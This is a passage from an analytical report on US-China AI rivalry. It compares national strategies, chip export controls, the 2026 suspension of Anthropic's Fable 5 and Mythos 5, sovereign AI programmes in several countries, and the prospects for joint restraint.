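American officials soon cited China's 2030 goal as a threat. Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as chairman and Robert Work as his deputy. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake the United States within a decade. It wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. It also wanted civilian federal spending on AI research to double every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026. On safety, it recommended more testing and a public commitment that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

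Washington followed the commission's advice on chips much more closely than its advice on research. The commission proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse to license sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and by 2023 all three had restricted such sales. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry. Under the commission's plan, civilian AI research would have received $16 billion in 2025, but the Biden administration asked for about $3 billion. Fear of China was enough to win export restrictions and money for chip factories, but not the research budget, which the commission had also justified by pointing to China.

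By July 2025 the stated US goal had grown from staying ahead to "global dominance". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by three senior officials including David Sacks, argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan sets no date for dominance and announces no overall budget. It mostly instructs agencies to remove rules, speed up permits or promote the use of AI. Its safety measures include research on controlling AI and tests of the most capable models for national security risks, but no limit on what companies may build.

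Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the plan's aim as supremacy in the race with China. The plan's two-page introduction doesn't name China and refers only to "our competitors". The plan first mentions China in an instruction to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Later chapters cover loopholes in export controls and Chinese influence in international bodies.

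One instruction requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI, and then adjust their own programmes. In terms of Richardson's equations, this would keep their reaction to the other side above zero.

### China's plans for wide use

Three days after Washington published its plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. In it, China called for rules made through the United Nations, shared safety standards and help for developing countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. China probably did not draft the plan as a reply to Washington's, although the two contrasted sharply. The conference takes place every summer, Beijing had published similar proposals in 2023, and three days is hardly enough to draft a 13-point plan, though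 Li could have revised his speech in that time.

A month later the State Council published guidelines for AI Plus, its main programme for spreading AI through the economy. The guidelines, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), set a target for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes this as integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy, but the State Council set the figure for devices and agents and didn't define the rate. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could reach 90 per cent without much change in how people work.

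The State Council doesn't mention a rival, AGI or a sum of money in these guidelines. The measures range from crop breeding to elderly care. On safety, the State Council wants officials to monitor risks such as bias and hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact) and prepare for emergencies, under an "inclusive and prudent" approach. A later plan for factories, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, adds the easier-to-check goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

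China's legislature approved a new five-year plan in March 2026 that discusses rivalry more openly. EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, says that "major-country rivalry is growing more intricate and intense than ever" and promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) links this promise to China's bid to lead in AI, but AI isn't on the list. The plan's most urgent language is about weak points in the supply chain, several of which foreign governments can exploit.

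Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the Chinese plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with seven of the world's 28 highest-scoring language models. The planners want to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", but they don't use such competitive language about having the most capable model. They promise only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, and the plan's chapters on AI contain no AI budget.

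*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) reports that Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's state planning agency, projected in March that the output of AI-related industries would pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council had set the same figure for 2030 in 2017. The figure stayed the same after ChatGPT, the American chip controls and DeepSeek's rise, though officials may have changed what they count.

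The plan also contains more on safety than the previous one. It calls for security assessments, registration of algorithms, and risk management throughout an AI system's life, with early warnings and emergency response. According to aisafetychina, the only specific dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

### American documents since the Action Plan

Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, according to the official list in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The order required the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data into an AI platform for scientific discovery. The department had 270 days to show that the platform could work on at least one major problem. Trump presented the mission as part of a race for technological dominance and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

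The order contained no new funds, and in December the department announced a first $320 million or so. At its 1944 share of GDP, the Manhattan Project would cost about $120 billion a year today, or 375 times as much. The mission also draws on the laboratories' existing budgets and the companies that joined it, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project still makes the government's effort look much larger than it is.

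The newest documents have less substance. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document in which the companies promise internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee. None of these promises is legally enforceable. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

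On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI risks. Its charter also covers the possible consequences of excessive regulation and whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. Clayton said in an interview that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

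The table applies the five questions to all of these documents.

| Document | Rival named | Goal | Deadline | Money | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI Development Plan, 2017 | "Major developed countries" | World's primary AI innovation centre | 2030 | No overall sum | Assessment capacity by 2025, fuller laws by 2030 |
| US: National Security Commission, 2021 | China | Stay ahead, be "AI-ready" | 2025 for readiness | $32 billion a year by 2026, proposed | Testing; humans decide on nuclear use |
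| US: AI Action Plan, July 2025 | China | Global dominance | None | No overall sum | Research and model testing |
| China: Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | None | Global rules through the UN | None | None | Shared standards |
| China: AI Plus, August 2025 | None | Wide use of AI devices and agents | 2027 and 2030 | No sum | Monitoring and emergency response |
| US: Genesis Mission, November 2025 | None | Faster scientific discovery | 270 days for a first demonstration | None in the order | Mainly security of data and systems |
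| China: Five-year plan, March 2026 | "Major-country rivalry" | Wide use, self-reliance in chips | 2030 | No sum in the AI chapters | Lifelong risk management |
| US: Super Intelligence documents, autumn 2026 | None | Keep the lead | 120 days for a report | None | Voluntary controls and audits |

None of the documents specifies a capability at which developers would have to stop. The Chinese documents set more target dates, mostly for AI adoption and industry size. The American documents set dates for reports and demonstrations but not for achieving dominance, so nobody could say when the United States had won and could safely slow down.

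### Is China racing to AGI?

Some American policymakers believe the United States and China both want to build AGI first. Others think China mainly wants to put AI to wide use, in which case the United States is racing a rival with a different goal. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) says the question is still hotly debated in Washington.

Much of the argument concerns one phrase in China's 2026 five-year plan, which encourages innovation in several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates the term as "artificial general intelligence". Trivium China calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI,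 and aisafetychina notes that exploring pathways implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. The plan also calls for building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", but lists it under brain science, alongside treatments for brain diseases.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that under Trump's order, "Super Intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing law until Congress changes the definition. An American official who promises to lead in superintelligence may therefore mean AI in general, including chatbots, which makes counts of the word harder to interpret.

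Chinese companies state their aims more plainly. In September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu said that AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already planned to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is about 127 billion yuan a year, more than twice the total of the 60 billion yuan national AI fund that Beijing set up in 2025. In September 2026 Alibaba announced a model with up to 10 trillion parameters and data centres with 20 gigawatts of capacity, Prensa Libre reports. In the same few days Z.ai and Xiaomi showed how their AI systems could improve themselves.

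Alibaba doesn't yet have the chips to fill the planned 20 gigawatts of data centres. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 20 gigawatts could run about 14 million of them. All of China was expected to have the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2026. Even if Chinese chips needed three times as much power for the same work, the finished data centres would hold nearly three times that much computing power. The plan also makes commercial sense without superintelligence, since one estimate cited by Prensa Libre puts the possible cloud revenue at $160 billion.

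Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 is better evidence of what the state wants. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first to build it would dominate, should have wanted every chip it could buy. The refusal is more consistent with wanting a secure industry by 2035, which leaves time to wait.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more this tells us than the phrase about general AI. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent belief that the Chinese state puts AGI first. A state with that aim would include the phrase with probability 0.8, and a state that mainly wanted wide use would include it with probability 0.5, because planners like to list everything. The phrase raises the analyst's belief to

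(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 41 per cent

Suppose that a state racing to AGI would refuse the H200 with probability 0.2, and a state seeking wide use and self-reliance would refuse it with probability 0.6. The belief that China is racing then falls to 19 per cent. An analyst who thought Beijing was refusing the chips mainly as a bargaining tactic would set the two probabilities closer together and change their mind less.

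China may also favour widespread use of AI because it lacks the chips for anything else. According to aisafetychina, Chinese planners treated AI mainly as frontier research in the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, and turned to productive use in the current one. Washington imposed its chip controls between the two plans, but ChatGPT also appeared in that period and made AI far more useful to ordinary businesses, which could explain the change instead. If the chip shortage was the cause, Beijing could aim for the frontier again once Chinese chip factories catch up.

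The American government isn't clearly racing to AGI either. In 2024 the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but Congress hasn't created one. In the Action Plan, the White House called slow adoption the main obstacle to realising AI's potential, which is close to the thinking behind AI Plus. But it also said America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", a goal with no counterpart in AI Plus.

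The claim that both sides are trying to build AGI first describes the leading companies in both countries better than it describes either government. The Chinese state's documents and its refusal of Nvidia's H200 chip suggest that its priorities are wide use of AI and self-reliance. This is a reason to worry less about a Chinese state project to build AGI, but if an American company slowed down, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still be trying to catch up. Beijing could also adopt their goal if one of them came close to AGI.

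### What the documents cannot show

A secret programme would not appear in a published strategy. The United States published nothing about the Manhattan Project while it was under way, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. An analyst today could look for leading AI researchers who stop publishing, or for large purchases of chips and electricity.

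Counting chips couldn't rule out a hidden Chinese project. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, about the size of the largest American clusters in 2024, would be 6 per cent of China's expected computing power at the end of 2026. Because smuggled chips would make up roughly a fifth of that total, a cluster this size could easily go unnoticed. It could train a strong model, though probably not one better than those of the American companies, which now use far more computing power.

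Military plans are at best partly public. Janes reports that China's armed forces are to prioritise "intelligentised" warfare under the five-year plan, but we can't tell from this which projects have funding. American agencies keep classified plans too. We also can't learn from a published strategy what leaders privately believe about AGI or which measures their officials will ignore. The absence of AGI from AI Plus is therefore decent evidence about what Beijing wants provincial officials to work on, but much weaker evidence about what a few scientists might be doing under military supervision.

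### Which measures answer a rival

In the American documents, the clearest responses to rivalry are the export controls, the effort to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, the tests of Chinese models for censorship, and the regular comparisons with foreign security services. The government would have no use for most of these without a rival.

The Action Plan's support for open-weight models is probably partly a response to Chinese competition. Six months after DeepSeek released R1, the White House wrote that America needs leading open models "founded on American values" because such models could become global standards. But American start-ups and universities would want open models anyway, and China's State Council made openness a principle of its AI policy in 2017, before the chip controls gave Chinese companies another reason to share their work.

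Among China's policies, the urgent measures for chips and basic software look most like a response to the United States. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in a state magazine, argues that American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then lead Washington to restrict more and develop faster. The timing partly supports this. The current five-year plan is China's first since the controls on advanced chips, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes, but official ambitions in high technology go back decades.

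Beijing has also been selective about independence from American technology. It presses companies to use domestic hardware but hasn't put the same pressure on their training methods, even though several have been accused of copying American models, according to the USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). This suggests that Beijing objects more to depending on American suppliers than to learning from American companies.

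Many of the other aims do not depend on having a rival. Both governments want AI in healthcare, farming, manufacturing, science and public services. In 2017 the State Council cited an ageing population and environmental pressures, and the 2026 plan describes weak demand and lagging rural modernisation. These domestic aims also create pressure to move quickly. A target of 70 per cent by 2027, set in August 2025, gives officials less than two and a half years.

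Rivalry appears most directly in American arguments against restraint. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold America back in its race with China. Without that race, he would lose this argument, but Chinese officials would still have a target of building an industry worth 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

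## How other countries respond to the two leaders

Most governments can't match American or Chinese spending on AI, but they still have to decide whose AI their ministries, banks and armies will use. Many now want sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a country controls itself instead of renting from foreign firms or states. None of them can control it completely, since even the United States depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch lithography machines.

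### What a smaller state can do

Most governments combine several of the choices in the table.

| Choice | Cost | Remaining dependence | Effect of the rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a national model | Tens of billions of dollars near the frontier, far less for a small model | Foreign chips | More attractive once a leader has cut off access |
| Buy from one leader | Usage fees | The supplier or its government can end the service | Better offers, but pressure to shut out the other side |
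| Run open-weight models | Chips, electricity and staff | New versions come from abroad | Chinese firms give strong models away, which may annoy Washington |
| Host data centres | Land, power and water | Export licences and foreign tenants | More demand for sites, which may become military targets |
| Specialise in part of the supply chain | Decades of investment | Foreign customers and parts | More bargaining power, and pressure to use it against China |
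| Shape the rules | Little public money, perhaps some lost business | Foreign firms can withhold products | The leaders resist limits on their own firms |

How much a country should pay for its own model depends on what it could use if a foreign supplier cut it off. Suppose the best American models are worth $20 billion a year more to a country than the best open-weight ones, and a national programme would cost $5 billion a year. If the programme's only purpose is insurance, it pays off only when the yearly chance of a year-long cut-off is above 25 per cent. The threshold would be higher if the national model were worse than the American one. If open-weight models improved until American access was worth only $10 billion extra, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Free Chinese models therefore weaken the case for building a national one, unless a government distrusts them too. A national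 programme can also train researchers and serve languages that foreign companies neglect, whether or not a cut-off happens.

Countries can protect themselves more cheaply by using several AI suppliers. The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), a South Korean opinion column, recommends systems that can switch between models from different companies and countries.

### How national strategies spread

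Canada and Japan published national AI strategies in March 2017, four months before China did, so the wave of strategies can't have begun as a response to China's. The United Arab Emirates followed in October 2017, and France, South Korea, India and Germany in 2018. South Korea had already reacted to a company's progress in March 2016, when its government promised 1 trillion won for AI over five years, days after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul.

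A government might copy countries that resemble it, respond to its economic competitors, or follow an international body's advice. Papyshev and Yarime (2023) offer some indirect evidence in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*. They read 31 national strategies and used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds words that tend to appear together. East Asian and post-Soviet governments wrote most about state-led development, and EU members wrote most about control, while the United States, Britain and Ireland gave private companies the leading role.

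These clusters fit the idea that governments copy their peers, but similar countries may also reach similar answers independently. The European Commission clearly influenced EU members, since it agreed with them in 2018 that each should have a strategy by mid-2019. To separate competition from copying, researchers would need to check whether countries adopted strategies soon after their trade rivals did. Papyshev and Yarime studied what the strategies contain, not when or why governments adopted them.

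### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in America and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time. *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from the Australian think tank ASPI, says the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

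Fear of China and Russia contributed to the US export order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to Portfolio's *Soha nem élt még ezzel a jogkörével az amerikai kereskedelmi minisztérium* (2026), US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Chinese and Russian military intelligence services could use the models. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* relays reports that American officials also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and that foreigners could copy it by distillation. Anthropic replied that the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American export control on a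 particular frontier model.

The US government relented within weeks. Fable 5 probably returned on 1 July, the date Moonshot's Randy Xian gave for its release. Mythos 5 returned at first only for selected American organisations, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Register reported, in an article copied on SoylentNews, that some allies later got limited access.

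Foreign leaders treated the episode as a warning, but mostly used it to support plans they already had. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to an existing £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against depending on a handful of AI tools. His government's November budget promises Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing capacity and mentions a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in the Canadian developer Cohere. But Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) describes the data-centre plans as building on the 2025 budget. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement that would give allies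 access to advanced American models. If they agree on one, allies would have less reason to build their own models.

### South Korea

South Korea is the clearest case of a country changing its plans. On 16 July its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the country would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) attributes the decision to the American clampdown. Bae stressed that AI makes it easy to find and exploit software flaws, which would have worried him even if South Korea had kept its access to Mythos. But he could have used American tools against that threat if he had trusted that they would remain available. The change was modest, since developers only had to train existing Korean models on security data.

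South Korea's existing models come from a national project that began in June 2025. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government gave five teams access to chips and asked them to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Three teams remain, and officials expect to choose two finalists in February 2027.

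South Korea's government now plans a frontier AI programme, separate from its sovereign model project, worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) and starting in March 2027. The frontier had moved faster than the government expected, and Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that Mythos convinced officials that the competition had changed. One professor Lee interviewed expects companies and agencies to abandon the national models if the frontier programme succeeds. The programme may fail, because the leaders could have moved on by the time a team reaches today's frontier.

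In November South Korean President Lee Jae Myung asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for AI and three "megaprojects" in chips, data centres and physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. That is nearly twice the amount for 2026, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment in record budget* (2026). Yi's *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget* (2026) reports that Lee also proposed a 162 trillion won fund for young people, new industries and the regions that would draw on unexpected tax revenue from the chip boom.

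South Korea's government also has domestic reasons for this spending. The cabinet presented the budget as a way to escape low growth as well as to compete in technology, according to Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle*. The rivalry also helps South Korea pay for its own AI, because American companies' spending on AI raises demand for memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix, and those sales bring in tax revenue.

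### India

India's programme to build its own models began partly as a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had made the goal look affordable. On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for Indian models and compared the country's stock of chips with DeepSeek's.

The American suspension had less visible effect. Weeks earlier, India had joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for cyber defence. Das and Aryan (2026) report in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* that an Indian official responded that the government would raise the matter diplomatically, and that it was already seeking a much larger budget for the second stage of its IndiaAI Mission. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign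 AI movement its strongest argument* that advocates of Indian AI outside government proposed a $5 billion annual fund.

Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* suggests in its headline that the ban led to the projects. But Indian developers had launched four models under the mission at a summit earlier in the year, so at least some of the support came before the ban. The 12 projects receive about 22 billion rupees (roughly a quarter of a billion US dollars) of the mission's 103.7 billion. Nearly half of the projects' share goes to BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay.

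These sums can pay for useful models in Indian languages but not for a rival to Fable 5. Experts cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* think India would need tens of billions of dollars and years of support to close its gap in compute. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, doesn't want the government to spend that much and instead recommends smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order*. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computers, and its maker can't switch it off. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a border clash in 2020, so Vembu's support for Chinese models shows how far fear of an American cut-off can shift opinion.

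### The European Union

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €150 billion it expected from private investors. The plan set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. This was three weeks after President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private data-centre project. The timing and scale suggest a response to America, though the EU had already begun to build smaller "AI factories" around its public supercomputers.

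Bulgaria, a small member state, is contributing €11 million to its new AI factory, half of the cost, and expects the EU to pay the rest. Investor.bg's *България ще осигури 11 млн. евро за новата фабрика за изкуствен интелект* reports that Bulgarian lawmakers were unhappy about another item in the same plans, nearly €6 million for licences from the American company Microsoft, which is more than half of Bulgaria's contribution to the factory.

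European companies have made similar choices. The EU depends on foreign suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products and services, and the Commission called the June suspension a reason to reduce that dependence. But most companies still put performance and speed ahead of control, according to researchers quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. In May 2026, for example, the French defence company Thales signed an agreement with Google to offer a "sovereign cloud" in Germany. Such a cloud can keep data in Europe, but Google remains subject to American law.

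The EU also responds by regulating AI. Its AI Act provides for model evaluations and incident reports, although the EU has delayed some of the Act's duties. In September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed Amodei's call to pace AI, and eight member states backed a call at the UN to control frontier models. The Brussels Times published an opinion article arguing that neither had any effect on the Trump–Xi summit, because Europe regulates products it doesn't make. That is a little too harsh, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may find one version of a model cheaper to maintain than two. But the company can also release its model late in Europe and carry on at full speed elsewhere.

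In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) puts more hope in such "middle powers". He wants Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia to build shared institutions for testing AI, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He accepts that these countries would have to work closely with the American companies they depend on.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has money, cheap energy and a small population, and it has concentrated on hosting data centres. To get American chips, its main AI company, G42, sold its investments in China and promised to remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. That much power could run about 3.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly twice as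 many as China was expected to have at the end of 2026.

American conditions shaped these decisions directly. The US government reviews the chip exports, and the Emiratis agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the US government approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, a small fraction of what the full campus would need, so it keeps its leverage over the project as the campus grows.

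The Emirates still use some Chinese technology. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. A government can exclude Chinese hardware to satisfy Washington while using Chinese software that anyone can download.

Hosting data centres also exposes a country to physical attack. On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the Emirates with drones, and it later threatened the $30 billion Stargate centre on the Abu Dhabi campus.

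### How the leaders compete for other countries

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The government can support approved packages with loans and guarantees. The United States also brings allies into its own projects. Japan has committed $500 million to the Genesis Mission, and the US Department of Energy is matching that sum, according to *The Bearish AI Headline That's Actually the Most Bullish Signal* (2026), an article on the investment site InvestorPlace.

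These offers are less attractive if buyers can't rely on them. The June suspension affected close allies, and since November even some data centres outside China have needed American licences because of who their customers are. The US government has security reasons for such measures, but each one encourages buyers to look for a second supplier.

Chinese companies compete on price and openness. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5, according to an article in The Brussels Times. American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, fell from about 70 to 30 per cent in a year. Their share of revenue may not have fallen as far. If American models handled 30 per cent of the tokens at GPT-5.5's price, and Chinese models handled the rest at V4 Flash's price, American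 companies would still collect 94 per cent of the revenue.

The Chinese government also uses diplomacy. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier, was established on 29 July 2026 with a focus on open-source models and developing countries. Members may gain training and a voice in standards, and Chinese companies gain contacts with future customers. But countries that use Chinese models also depend on their suppliers. China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, so a country could keep the models it has downloaded but lose access to their successors if Beijing or the companies stopped releasing them.

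Many governments avoid choosing between the leaders. Malaysia, where Z.ai has helped build AI infrastructure, announced a sovereign AI cloud in its 2027 budget to keep strategic data under national control. In the budget speech, the prime minister also promised young people 100,000 more free AI subscriptions and added ChatGPT to the scheme, according to The Rakyat Post's *Budget 2027* (2026).

### A model of AI sovereignty

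*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how such choices could reinforce one another. In their model, a country that uses more AI needs more chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Shortages prompt investment, and after a delay the new capacity lets AI use grow again. If the investment comes too late, the shortage stops the growth. The delays differ between resources, so a country can have plenty of chips but not the electricity to run them. Using foreign models, data centres and workers postpones these limits but doesn't remove them.

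Rivalry adds another feedback loop. A government that judges its AI against an adversary's invests more as the adversary's AI grows, and the adversary then does the same. Each side can also attack inputs that the other is short of. Clancy and Naugle point to Iran's strikes in the Emirates and suggest that an adversary could encourage local opposition to data centres or power lines.

Clancy and Naugle have not fitted their model to data, but they plan a numerical version. Their diagrams show the direction of each effect but not its size, so we can't use the model to determine whether rivalry would outweigh the shortages.

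Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's sovereignty by dividing the compute it controls by all the compute it uses. A country with 10 units of its own and 30 rented abroad scores 25 per cent. If a foreign government cut off the rented units, the score would rise to 100 per cent, even though the country had lost three-quarters of its computing power. A government that looked only at this score could make itself weaker, so Clancy and Naugle measure national power separately.

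### Do these states change the pace?

The strongest argument that other countries speed up the race is based on what they supply to the leaders. National programmes buy Nvidia's chips, and Gulf states offer money, land and electricity. This support matters more as American companies face local opposition at home, which a company can get around if it can build in Abu Dhabi. Such opposition blocked or delayed some 75 American data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times.

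They could also slow the race, because a few of them are home to suppliers that neither leader can replace quickly, such as ASML, TSMC and the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. If their governments acted together, they could keep both leaders from adding much compute for years. So far the Dutch and Japanese governments have used this power only against China. Using it against the United States would harm the supplier countries far more. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, ASML's machines contain American parts, and President Lee's proposed fund depends on the chip boom continuing.

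The case that other countries have little effect on the two leaders is strongest for national models. South Korea's $3.5 billion frontier programme is less than 2 per cent of even $200 billion of American private spending. Capri reports that the two leaders accounted for over 70 per cent of global AI investment in 2025 and 80 per cent of breakthrough research. If South Korea and India cancelled their models, OpenAI and DeepSeek would have no reason to slow down.

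National models probably add almost nothing to how fast frontier AI advances. Hosting data centers may add more if power shortages in the United States get worse. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines have already affected the pace, but mainly by widening the gap between the two leaders. To slow both leaders, these suppliers would have to accept large losses and defy the United States, which protects several of them. None of their governments has proposed doing so.

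## Whether rival states can slow down or stop together

Without pressure from the countries that supply their chips, the United States and China would have to choose joint restraint themselves. "Slowing down" can mean several policies.

A state can slow down alone without an agreement or inspectors, but a leader gives up part of its lead and a follower falls further behind. If two states slow down together, each has to judge how fast the other is going. They can also agree to halt a defined kind of work, such as training runs above a certain size. Or they can accept narrow limits, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, without slowing the rest of their AI work.

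The terms also affect who benefits. Suppose China is seven months behind at today's speed. If both countries halve their pace, China needs 14 months to reach today's American level, so the American lead lasts twice as long. If they instead agree that nobody may build anything more capable than today's best American model, China can continue until it catches up. The leader would therefore prefer an equal slowdown, while the follower would prefer a common ceiling, even if both want restraint equally. A ceiling is also easier to check. One forbidden training run proves a violation, but an inspector would need a full account of a country's research to prove that it is working at half speed.

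### How earlier rivals held back

The United States considered holding back alone in the autumn of 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, earlier than most American officials expected, and some physicists wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed it. Six wanted the country to renounce the weapon, and argued that American atomic bombs could deter the Soviet Union from using one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a state would have to test such a bomb and others could probably detect the test. American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test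 by collecting radioactive dust.

President Truman rejected their advice in January 1950. According to accounts of the final meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and decided within minutes. Soviet scientists had been working on designs since 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

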